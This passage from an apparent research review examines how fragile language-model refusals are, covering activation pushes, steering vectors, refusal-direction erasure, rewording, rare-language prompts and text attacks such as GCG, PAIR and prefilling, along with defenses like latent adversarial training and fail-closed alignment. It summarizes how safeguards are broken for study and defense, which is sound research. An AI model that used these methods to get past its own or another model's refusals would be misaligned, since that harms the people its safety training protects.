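An exponent could help researchers compare margins measured at different layers. If pushes towards the boundary grow eightfold between layer 5 and layer 25, a margin of 0.01 at layer 5 corresponds to one of 0.08 at layer 25. This conversion works only for the direction in which they measured the growth, and only while the layers respond in proportion to the push.

Real layers are nonlinear, so the exponent also varies from one activation to another, and that variation may reveal where a boundary lies. Farid cites a study of small classifiers in which the exponents were highest along ridges separating the classes. Finlayson and colleagues found velocity barriers between activations, which are similar to these ridges. An average exponent for the whole model would not help locate such a ridge between refusal and compliance.

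### From layers to tokens

During generation, a disturbance can also change a token, and the model then reads the changed text at every later step.

Jaca and colleagues ran the same prompt twice, adding a tiny random disturbance to its token vectors, and always took the most probable next token. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference between their hidden states could even shrink. That difference jumped once the runs chose different tokens. Because it did not grow smoothly, they could not obtain a robust overall exponent for its growth. They suggest instead counting the tokens until the two texts first differ.

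Farid writes that nobody has measured the exponent for generation, but the review's table lists two studies of diverging texts, including this one, as measurements. Both can be true if the studies measured divergence without establishing a reliable rate. Farid also treats it as a conjecture that some prompts lie in the basin of a repetitive loop.

Even when the exponent before the jump is small or negative, a small disturbance can change the next token if the top two candidates have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.90 and the first word of a compliant answer has 0.05. A disturbance can shift these probabilities a lot without changing the text. If the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.47, a much smaller disturbance can change the first word, and perhaps the rest of the answer.

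Jaca and colleagues also limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token the texts never diverged, because the disturbance could not reach later tokens. With very small windows they diverged almost at once. With medium windows they often stayed identical, because the disturbed tokens left the window before they could change any new token. With large windows the disturbed prompt stayed in the window and the texts diverged later. A normal chat model can attend to the whole prompt while it answers, so a push to the prompt's activations can still affect an answer that began as a refusal.

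### Refusal as an absorbing state

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, treat text generation as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Text generation fits this description if the state is all the text in the model's context window. They begin by assuming that refusal is an absorbing state, meaning one the chain never leaves, so once the model has written a refusal, it cannot go on to produce harmful text.

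They then relax this to near-absorption, where the chance of leaving the refusal state is at most a small δ. They treat training as a series of updates that each raise the probability of staying in that state. In their two-state example, the model starts with a 0.7 chance of staying, which rises to 0.773 after the first update and 0.839 after the second. For δ = 0.01, the theorem gives 65 updates.

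The theorem is little evidence of whether real training has this effect, because it assumes that every update makes refusal harder to leave. Adding the updates in the example also takes the probability past 1 at the sixth update, so Kao and colleagues rescale the probabilities in their simulations. Updates of this kind had to lower the chance of leaving, which fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 in a simulated chain with four states.

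If each step is one token, a 1 percent chance of leaving at each step would give a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of leaving at some point during a 40-token refusal.

Kao and colleagues tested refusal in real models by training three small ones to refuse, using 100 harmful instructions, and scoring their answers to 330 others. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.35 without this training and 0.42 to 0.61 with it, depending on where the refusals appeared in the training examples. These scores measure how safe the answers were. Testing absorption would have required letting a model begin a refusal and counting how often it then complied. A refusal that holds to the end of an answer may still fail after the user's next message, so Liu, Chong and colleagues defined safety persistence over turns.

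#### A trap that researchers have measured

Repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or sentence over and over, come closer to a measured trap. Farid let GPT-2 continue 40 prompts, always taking the most probable token, and 37 ended in a loop. If the model samples at random instead, it can escape by choosing another token. With a single alternative, the chance of escape at one step is

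e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

where Δ is the gap between the two tokens' logits and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice is. The smallest gap in each cycle typically rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth. At T = 1, that lowers the chance of escape at the weakest step from 41 percent to 9 percent. The loop becomes harder to leave because each repetition adds the same text to the context.

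The same formula applies to any two competing tokens, including the first word of a refusal and the first word of a compliant answer. Ordinary sampling gives every token some chance, so no refusal is strictly absorbing, meaning impossible to leave. A sampler that discards improbable tokens can make a refusal absorbing by removing every token that would lead out of it. The loops also make it more plausible that the words already written kept activations in the refusal basin in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment.

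### Leaving a correct answer and returning to it

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested whether a model moves more easily from a correct answer to a false one than the reverse. The experiment sampled 20 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. On 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct answers and at least two hallucinated ones. For example, when asked to complete a sentence naming the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes wrote Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes Yangon. The correct and hallucinated answers usually diverged at the first token.

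For eight of these prompts, Akarlar copied an activation at one layer and one token from a hallucinated run into a correct one, and vice versa, then let the model continue. The table shows how often the answer switched.

| Patch | Correct to hallucinated | Hallucinated to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 87.5% | 33.3% |
| Average over 28 layers | 68.5% | 16.0% |
| Layer 20, one token | 58.3% | 12.5% |
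| Layer 20, four tokens | 75.0% | 33.3% |

Corrupting one step was usually enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Corrections succeeded less often, and worked better when they continued over several tokens. Akarlar interprets this as evidence that hallucination is a stable basin that a model enters more easily than it leaves.

The averages are better evidence than the rates at the best layers, because each layer's rate comes from only 24 trials and the best rates are the highest of 28. The 87.5 percent comes from layer 20, where the same one-token patch gave 58.3 percent in the later experiment.

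The asymmetry may also have a simpler cause. When the model answered these prompts again without a patch, it was correct only 10.4 percent of the time, so patches towards the wrong answer pushed it towards the wrong or unclassifiable answers it usually gave anyway. Akarlar's controls covered only recovery. A control for corruption would patch a correct run with an activation from another correct run and count how often the model still went wrong.

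The study also found that activations at the end of the prompt predicted how often the model would hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.78. Within single categories, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for those with false premises and 0.45 for factual ones, none statistically significant. The activations therefore seem to have mainly reflected the prompt's category, and the overall correlation is weak evidence that the model had already settled into a basin for each prompt.

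None of these prompts tested refusal. If a model is easier to push towards whatever it usually does, a chat model that nearly always refuses a request should be harder to move into compliance than back into refusal. If wrong answers are more stable for some other reason, the asymmetry might be reversed. Patching between refused and compliant runs of the same prompt could distinguish these possibilities if both directions had controls.

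### Endpoints of conversations and loops

As a model reads its own output, the context keeps growing, so the full state never repeats. Researchers therefore look for recurring patterns in the recent text.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. A separate text encoder turned each reply into a vector. The models' replies started close together and moved towards different regions, which Ko and Geiping call attractor-like basins. As an earlier example, they cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 often drifted into a "spiritual bliss" state when talking to itself.

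Ko and Geiping's separation score divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. The score can never fall below 1, and it can exceed 1 without any separation, although Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. For example, if two models each had half their endpoints at −1 and half at +1, the two sets would overlap completely and the score would be 2.

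The researchers' checks provide better evidence. The models still moved to distinct regions when the researchers removed the opposing roles, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar places. But these regions reflect style and stance, and the debates did not test refusal.

#### How much text it takes to redirect a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how stable such patterns are. Kaplanski fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps, mainly with GPT-4o mini, and inserted extra text partway through, then sorted the endpoints into clusters of similar text.

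In loops that kept a growing transcript, half of the runs with about 40 inserted tokens ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. Random sampling alone made two undisturbed runs end in different clusters about 35 percent of the time, so the inserted text accounted for only about 15 percentage points. The largest effect above this baseline was 32 points, at 400 tokens.

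Inserted text was more likely to have a lasting effect when the loop kept more of the history. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left 36 percent of runs outside their original cluster at the end. With the full history, the same insertion left about 50 percent outside, and inserting 1,500 tokens left 75 to 80 percent outside. Both setups used the same model, so the apparent depth of a basin depended partly on the software around the model.

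The rule for updating the text can even make a model look fragile. In some loops, each output replaced the previous text, so inserted text became the new state and nearly every run appeared to switch, although the model had not needed to change its behavior. When the model read the insertion but the software did not store it as the next state, only 12 to 32 percent of runs switched.

Kaplanski did not study refusal, but the same errors could affect a latent margin. A model that samples its answers may sometimes comply without any push, so a curve of compliance against push size should start from that baseline rate. A push may also produce one compliant sentence before the model returns to refusing, so the result can depend on the answer's length.

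### Basins on a map of prompts

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioral attraction basins" to mean connected regions on a map of prompts where answers were scored as harmful. These basins cover 93.9 percent of the map's filled cells for Llama-3-8B, 64.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5-Mini. Each point is a separate prompt with its own answer, and nothing moves between points over time. A large basin therefore shows that many kinds of prompt led to harmful answers, but not whether a disturbed model returns to refusing or how large a change to its activations would end its remaining refusals.

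## Measures taken from outputs, and failures under ordinary text

Most of the measurements so far require access to a model's activations. Users of a closed model don't have that access, but they can read its answers and sometimes its token probabilities. If a thin margin affected these outputs, evaluators could look for it without changing anything inside the model, and might learn which refusals text alone can break.

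### The refusal-affirmation logit gap

A refusal usually shows in the first word of the answer. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, therefore compare two sets of possible first tokens after a harmful prompt: those that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and those that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Certainly". The refusal-affirmation logit gap is

gap = highest logit among refusal tokens − highest logit among affirmative tokens

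At a sampling temperature of 1, the best refusal token is e^gap times as likely as the best affirmative one. A gap of 1.5 makes it 4.5 times as likely, and a gap of 12.7 makes it more than 300,000 times as likely.

Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful prompts in the base and chat versions of three small models:

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
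| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

In every pair, the chat version had the wider gap on at least 97.5 percent of prompts. Attack texts that closed more of the gap tended to succeed more often, and this held even for random text.

The gap is closely related to a latent margin. If it uses the average logit of each set instead of the highest, it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, like the score w·h + b in the background section. The same distance formula gives the smallest change to that activation that would bring the gap to zero. But this margin is for one token at the end of the model. In the models that Jiang and colleagues built, the later layers had mostly corrected the activation by the end, so the gap could be large even though a small change at the middle layer would end the refusal.

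Li and Liu warn against comparing gaps between models with different tokenizers, and their results support the warning. The Llama model's median gap was more than eight times the Qwen model's, yet a set of eight attack texts broke refusals on 91 percent of the prompts for Llama and 95 percent for Qwen.

### What the first token misses

In the three chat models, the first token came from the refusal set on 92 to 99 percent of prompts. Most of the exceptions were longer openings such as "I'm sorry, but", which a one-token measure doesn't capture.

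The result can also depend on how the researcher combines the tokens' logits. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) defines the gap as the average logit of the refusal tokens minus that of the affirmative tokens. Suppose two refusal tokens have logits of 20 and 12 and two affirmative tokens have 18 and 17. The gap between the highest logits is 2, which correctly predicts that the most probable token is a refusal. The gap between the averages is −1.5, which predicts compliance. In practice, the sign of the averaged gap matched the model's behaviour on 94 to 100 percent of harmful prompts, but a rule that always predicted refusal would also do well on models that refuse most such prompts.

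The rest of an answer can contradict its opening. Liu, Li and Wu switched off ten neurons (single units inside the MLPs) in a small Qwen model, then asked it to confirm that London was the capital of France. It answered "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France.

A much smaller refusal gap does not always lead to harmful compliance. In Qwen3-4B, switching off 50 of about 350,000 neurons reduced the average refusal gap by 57 percent on 200 harmful prompts, while switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers barely changed it. On another 520 prompts, switching off the same 50 neurons changed the form of 80 percent of the answers, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal. Only three answers contained harmful content, all with disclaimers. But in a smaller test in the same paper, 12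 of 14 refusals became compliance. The two tests may have counted compliance differently, since an answer can drop the stock refusal and still withhold what the user asked for.

Measuring the gap also requires the model's token scores. If a closed model's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, they may not include an affirmative token.

### Unit 42's ratio

Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has proposed a number from the same study as a possible "safety fragility score". The group reports that the number explains 81 percent of the variance across 13 models in how vulnerable their safety behaviour is to a small targeted change.

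The number compares two contributions to the refusal gap at the last layer:

ratio = |contribution of the layer's MLP| / |contribution of the residual stream entering the layer|

The ratio for Qwen3-4B is 0.57, which means the MLP contributes 5.7 logits for every 10 that the stream contributes. A low ratio means that earlier layers have largely determined the first token.

The gap falls by 81 percent after the researchers switch off 50 neurons, but the model still almost never gave harmful answers in the 520-prompt test of Qwen3-4B. The study did not test whether the ratio predicts the success of text attacks. Some relation between the ratio and the fall in the gap is expected, because the researchers calculate both from the same gap.

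Some models depart widely from the trend. The ratio is 0.62 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.20 in Gemma-3-4B, but the gap fell by 39 percent in both. In Gemma-2-9B it did not fall at all. The ratio's definition is also unclear. The formula counts only the last layer's MLP, but according to a later passage, the ratio reflects the layer's total contribution, and an MLP-only version explained only 52 percent of the variance. The ratio has not been tested against actual attacks, so it is premature to call it a fragility score.

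### Narrow token margins and small pushes

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested more directly whether a small push to the activations changes the text where the top two tokens have nearly equal logits (low margin). They had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B debate health-care financing for 20 rounds, always taking the most probable token. They chose both low-margin positions and positions where the first token was far ahead (high margin). They then pushed the activation once, near the end of the model's 28 layers, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens.

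The text changed in 604 of 5,120 low-margin trials (11.8 percent) and in none of 2,560 high-margin trials. The low-margin trials included 640 at each of eight relative push sizes from 0 to 1. By subtraction, the text changed in 52 percent of the trials at size 1, 20 percent at size 0.3, and about 4 percent at smaller non-zero sizes.

The direction of the push also mattered. Pushes calculated to narrow the margin changed the text in 43 percent of trials, compared with 2.5 percent for pushes of the same size, at the same positions, calculated to widen it. The low-margin effect also held when tested on words rather than punctuation, on five other policy debates and on a smaller Qwen model.

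Near the end of the model, a push acts almost directly on the logits, so a strong relation is unsurprising. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say that their directional test only checks an expected effect, and that the token margin is not a calibrated distance. They followed 15 of the texts with a changed token to the end of the debate, and only three led to a different final decision. The experiment didn't include refusals or pushes at middle layers, where most of the refusal experiments apply them.

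### Changing the random seed

An evaluator with no access to logits can ask the same question repeatedly. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, using five random seeds per temperature. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label changed at least once.

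| Model | Refusal rate | Changed, temperature 0 | Changed, temperature 1 | Changed, all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Qwen 3 refused most often but also had the largest share of prompts whose label changed, so a model's refusal rate is weak evidence of how stable its refusals are.

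However, one change in 20 runs is a sensitive criterion, because a prompt that the model refuses 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of meeting it (1 − 0.95²⁰). Many of the prompts were also borderline. Nearly 90 percent of 112 requests involving copyrighted material were highly unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm.

At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the seed shouldn't matter. Larsen attributes the remaining changes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to errors by the judge. The judge's errors alone account for at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5. Rounding differences are in effect very small random pushes, so a refusal that they reverse must have been close to failing at some point in the answer.

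Resampling can detect only the narrowest first-token gaps. If only two tokens compete and the temperature is 1, a gap of 3 gives the affirmative token a 4.7 percent chance, so it would often appear at least once in 20 runs. A gap of 12 gives it a 0.0006 percent chance, so a refusal with that gap would look as stable as one with a gap of 20.

### Changing the words

Rewording a prompt changes the model's activations, so it can test refusals that resampling leaves unchanged. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tried 25 rewordings of each of 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, for a total of 3,274 runs. Both models still refused about 95 percent of the time, but at least one rewording produced partial or full compliance for 31.8 percent of the original GPT-4.1 prompts and 27.7 percent of the original GPT-4o prompts.

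If all refusals were equally strong, so that every rewording had the same independent chance of success, about 74 percent of the prompts for GPT-4.1 and 67 percent for GPT-4o would have failed at least once. The actual shares are lower because the failures clustered on a minority of prompts. Gu and colleagues found similar clustering in their experiments, where prompts that failed under a push at one layer tended to fail at others.

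The content of the request mattered more than the wording. Requests for ransomware text succeeded in 24 percent of runs on GPT-4.1 and 16 percent on GPT-4o, while requests for malware code never succeeded. Some rewordings asked for a more general description than the original prompt, so a partial answer doesn't always mean that the original refusal was weak. Because both models are closed, Heverin couldn't check whether the prompts whose refusals failed also had thin latent margins.

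Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models on translated prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in languages common on the web but only 43.9 percent in rare ones such as Swahili and Burmese. The researchers used the common languages to compute a direction in the activations from harmless to harmful prompts, then measured each activation's component along it. In the rare languages, this component still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its value for harmful prompts was lower than in the common languages.

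When the researchers added this direction to the activations in Qwen2.5-7B, the model refused more often in the rare languages, but they had to add more of it than in the common languages to reach the highest refusal rate. So ordinary text can move activations in a direction that also weakens refusal when researchers move them that way directly. This experiment does not measure the latent margin, because it restored refusals instead of ending them. The model also answered some prompts no matter how much of the direction the researchers added, so a shift along this one direction does not explain every failure.

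### Steering that leaves ordinary refusals intact

The closest evidence on whether thin margins predict failures under ordinary text comes from models steered for a benign purpose. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tried to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models and tested the steered models on harmful prompts, first alone and then with jailbreak text in front. The table shows the percentage of safe answers without steering and the range of percentage-point changes across the five methods.

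| Model | Plain prompts | Change when steered | With jailbreak text | Change when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Goyal and Daumé describe the drop for Llama-3.1-8B as 35 to 55 percent, which is relative to the starting value of 55 percent.

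A margin would explain this pattern. Suppose a model refuses while some internal score is positive, and a plain harmful prompt scores 10. If steering lowers the score by 4 and jailbreak text lowers it by 7, the model still refuses under either one alone but not under both. An evaluator who tested the steered model only on plain prompts would still see it refuse, although its margin had shrunk from 10 to 6. Goyal and Daumé found some support for this in Qwen-2.5-7B, where jailbreak text moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. But their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer, and they did not measure how far the activations were from the point where the model stops refusing.

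The plain refusals also survived partly because the researchers chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless-sounding prompts from compliance with plain harmful ones. They did not use jailbreak text to choose it.

In *Steering Externalities*, by contrast, benign vectors also weakened refusals of plain harmful prompts. Steering towards compliance raised these prompts' success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2 to 38.5 percent, and steering towards JSON output raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0 to 11.5 percent. An ordinary count of refusals would have detected these changes. One text attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 77 to 95 percent with compliance steering and to 89 percent with JSON steering. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, so measuring the logit gap before and after steering might give an early warning.

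### What overlap with the refusal direction leaves unexplained

A developer could check a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction before using it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested how well this overlap predicts a vector's effect on an attack's success, using six models and vectors for traits such as sycophancy. Under one simple text attack, the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85 to 91 percent of the variance in that effect in five models, but only 2 percent in the smallest model, Qwen 3B.

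Removing the overlap helped much less than these figures suggest. When the researchers removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average effect on attack success fell by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. For Qwen 14B under the same attack, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods likewise made its steering vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusals, yet the share of safe answers under jailbreak text still fell by 9 to 25 points.

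The two-number example shows how this can happen. The model refuses while the score w·h − 5 is positive, with w = (3, 4). Suppose a researcher estimates the refusal direction as (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with w. A push of (0, −1) is perpendicular to that estimate but lowers the score by 4, while a push of (−1, 0), directly opposite to it, lowers the score by only 3. A vector's cosine with the estimated direction could still predict the harm well if vectors that oppose that direction also tend to oppose the parts of refusal it misses. The audit also suggests that later layers may recreate a component that the researchers removed.

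### Can text reach the edited states?

Steering may put a model into states that no user could produce with a prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions about the model and its weights, a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. The result of adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing on another. Even if someone chose the vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

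In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the researchers could recover a prompt from its natural activations, but with steered activations, no first token matched. The nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, which the model still refused. When the researchers put enough examples of compliance before harmful requests, the model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

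Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering does not by itself show that a prompt could do the same. This is right, but their theorem doesn't make latent margins irrelevant. It would apply equally to a change a billionth the size of the activation, which would almost never alter the answer. Refusal depends on which region an activation is in, and a prompt can put the activation in the region of compliance without matching any particular steered point. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

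A text attack may also cross the refusal boundary at a different point from the shortest push, and text may only be able to cross it farther away. A wide margin would therefore mean that text has to move the activations a long way, but a thin margin wouldn't show that any text moves them in the right direction. Text attacks and steering can differ greatly in their results. One Llama-3-8B model with extra safety training, for example, complied with none of 572 harmful prompts under a simple text attack but with 91 percent under steering. This comparison covers only one text attack, and the researchers identified refusals by stock phrases, so nonsense could have counted as compliance.

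Models that are vulnerable to changes in their activations are sometimes, but not reliably, more vulnerable to text attacks. The success rates of simple jailbreak prompts did not consistently differ between the models that Jiang and colleagues built and the originals, although an optimised text search broke the constructed Llama model more often than the original. Among models trained to forget hazardous biology, Che and colleagues found that the results of attacks on activations or weights helped predict the success of private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Adding the activation and weight results to those of known text attacks also improved predictions of each model's worst failure under text. For refusal, a more direct test would measure the latent margin of many prompts in one model, then check whether the prompts with the smallest margins fail first under text attacks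 chosen in advance.

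## Training meant to widen the margin

If the latent margin is a real property of a model, training the model to withstand harmful pushes should widen it and help the model resist attacks not used in the training. Studies of such training therefore test the measurement as well as the defence. But most check only whether the retrained model resists attacks and do not measure how much the margin changed.

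### Latent adversarial training

In latent adversarial training, a search alters a model's activations to make it fail, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model succeeds anyway. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, extended it to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to prevent failures that developers had not foreseen, not to stop people who can alter activations, and they used altered activations as a substitute for inputs that nobody had thought to test.

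Their search looked for any push that made the correct answer unlikely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the search at a particular failure. Each of their training examples contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, and each training step has two parts:

1. With the weights fixed, find a push δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
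2. With δ fixed, adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

The search uses gradient descent and shrinks the change to the activations whenever it exceeds ε. It alters the activations of the prompt's tokens at four layers at once, with a separate limit for each layer. To keep the model useful, the researchers also train it on ordinary conversations or penalise changes in its answers to them.

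The two-number example from the background section shows the intended effect. The model refuses while w·h + b is positive, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4), so the margin is 4. If ε is 4.5, the search can move the activation to (0.3, 0.4), where the score is −2.5 and the model complies. Suppose training raises b to −2. The score at that point becomes 0.5, so the model refuses. The margin is now 23/5, or 4.6, which is slightly larger than ε.

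Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with six kinds of text attack. The last column combines pushes to the internal activations with pushes to the input embeddings.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With adversarial pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
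| AutoPrompt (automated text search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (automated text search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training included plain harmful requests but none of the other five attacks, so resistance to altered activations seems to carry over to text. But the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the latent pushes, because there is no Llama-3 model trained with embedding pushes alone. The absolute rates are also uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from manual checks that, in some cases, most of the answers their judge counted as successful attacks may have been harmless.

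The training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. On Llama-2-7B, a leading method of adversarial training against text attacks needed over 700 times as many passes through the model but did better on only one measure.

### Training on random pushes

In their 2025 preprint, Gu and colleagues tried layer-wise adversarial patch training, which takes less computation because it omits the search. They first collected 4,862 cases in which a random push had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and recorded the layer of each push. They then trained the model on 60 percent of these cases, adding a random push at the recorded layer and teaching the model to give its original safe answer.

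Training lasted 20 steps and took less than a minute. The researchers then averaged the retrained weights with the original ones. They gave the retrained weights the largest share, up to one half, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within 5 points of the original model's. The table shows the weakest layer before and after training, the compliance rate there, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

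| Model | Share of retrained weights | Weakest layer | Compliance at that layer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 20% | 17 → 16 | 33% → 20% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50% | 9 → 7 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 30% | 27 → 14 | 44% → 25% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 14 → 19 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
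| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 20% | 23 → 15 | 40% → 20% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 17 → 14 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

Compliance fell in all six models. It fell least in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the final model is a weighted average that gives the original weights 90 percent. Averaging limits the loss of capability but also discards much of the training, so the models that lose little capability are not always the ones whose compliance falls most.

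These results are weak evidence that the worst-case margin grew. The main test used the same kind of random push as the training, at the same relative size of 1. An adaptive test would have searched each retrained model for a new harmful direction, and the group's own gradient-based pushes could have done this. Gu and colleagues also trained models on the same safe answers without pushes, but they compared only the running time and memory use of these models, not their robustness. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra training on safe answers.

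It is also unclear whether random pushes are a good substitute for searched ones. As a control, Casper and colleagues trained models under random pushes of the same size. Searched pushes gave better results for an image classifier at every balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness, but not always for a text classifier.

#### The weakest layer can move

In the 2026 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues emphasise that the weakest layer changed after training. They warn of a "whack-a-mole" problem, in which strengthening one layer leaves another as the weakest.

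Suppose a model has a margin of 0.10 at layer 14 and 0.15 at layer 19, and training raises the first to 0.20 but leaves the second unchanged. A test at layer 14 would show that the margin had doubled. But an attacker who can choose the layer would switch to layer 19, so the margin against that attacker would rise only from 0.10 to 0.15.

The actual results were better than this example. Compliance fell across all layers, including those the training had not targeted, so the new weakest layer was still stronger than the old one had been before training. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the weakest layer's move from 14 to 19 may be noise, since the group's tests of the original model had already disagreed between those two layers. The larger moves in the two bigger base models, from 27 to 14 and from 23 to 15, are harder to attribute to noise. Either way, comparing the margin before and after training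 requires a full scan of the layers each time.

### Spreading refusal over several mechanisms

Arditi and colleagues ended most of their models' refusals by erasing one direction from the models' activations. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models fail-open, because losing one part of the refusal mechanism is enough to let harmful requests through. They train models to refuse in several ways, so that if any one is lost, the others still work.

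Training runs for ten rounds. In each round, Coalson and Hong use a gradient search to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. While the model processes harmful prompts, they erase this direction and all those found in earlier rounds from the activations at every layer and token, and train the model to refuse anyway. On harmless prompts, they erase nothing and keep the answers close to the original model's.

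In Llama-3-8B, erasing all ten directions after training raised compliance from 0 to only 1 percent. When the training had erased only the newest direction in each round, compliance reached 97 percent. But the test that gave 1 percent repeated the intervention used in training. When Coalson and Hong ran the gradient search again on the finished model and erased the one direction it found, the model complied with 17 percent of prompts. Refusal was therefore less redundant than the first test suggested.

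The next table compares the original models, models with latent adversarial training (LAT) and fail-closed models. The second column gives the average success rate of six text attacks. Three of these are adaptive, meaning that Coalson and Hong optimised them against each trained model. The third column gives the compliance rate after erasing one refusal direction, averaged over two ways of estimating it. The last column gives the compliance rate on 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that only sound dangerous.

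| Model | Text attacks: original / LAT / fail-closed | After erasure: original / LAT / fail-closed | Harmless prompts answered: original / LAT / fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2 / 1.3 / 1.0% | 65.0 / 5.0 / 0.8% | 72 / 10 / 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 / 2.0 / 0.5% | 92.5 / 37.5 / 8.5% | 98 / 60 / 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9 / 3.3 / 1.1% | 92.0 / 46.8 / 0.8% | 98 / 76 / 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 / 3.2 / 4.6% | 52.0 / 0.3 / 0.0% | 100 / 74 / 76% |
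| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 / 0.6 / 1.1% | – | 94 / 86 / 96% |

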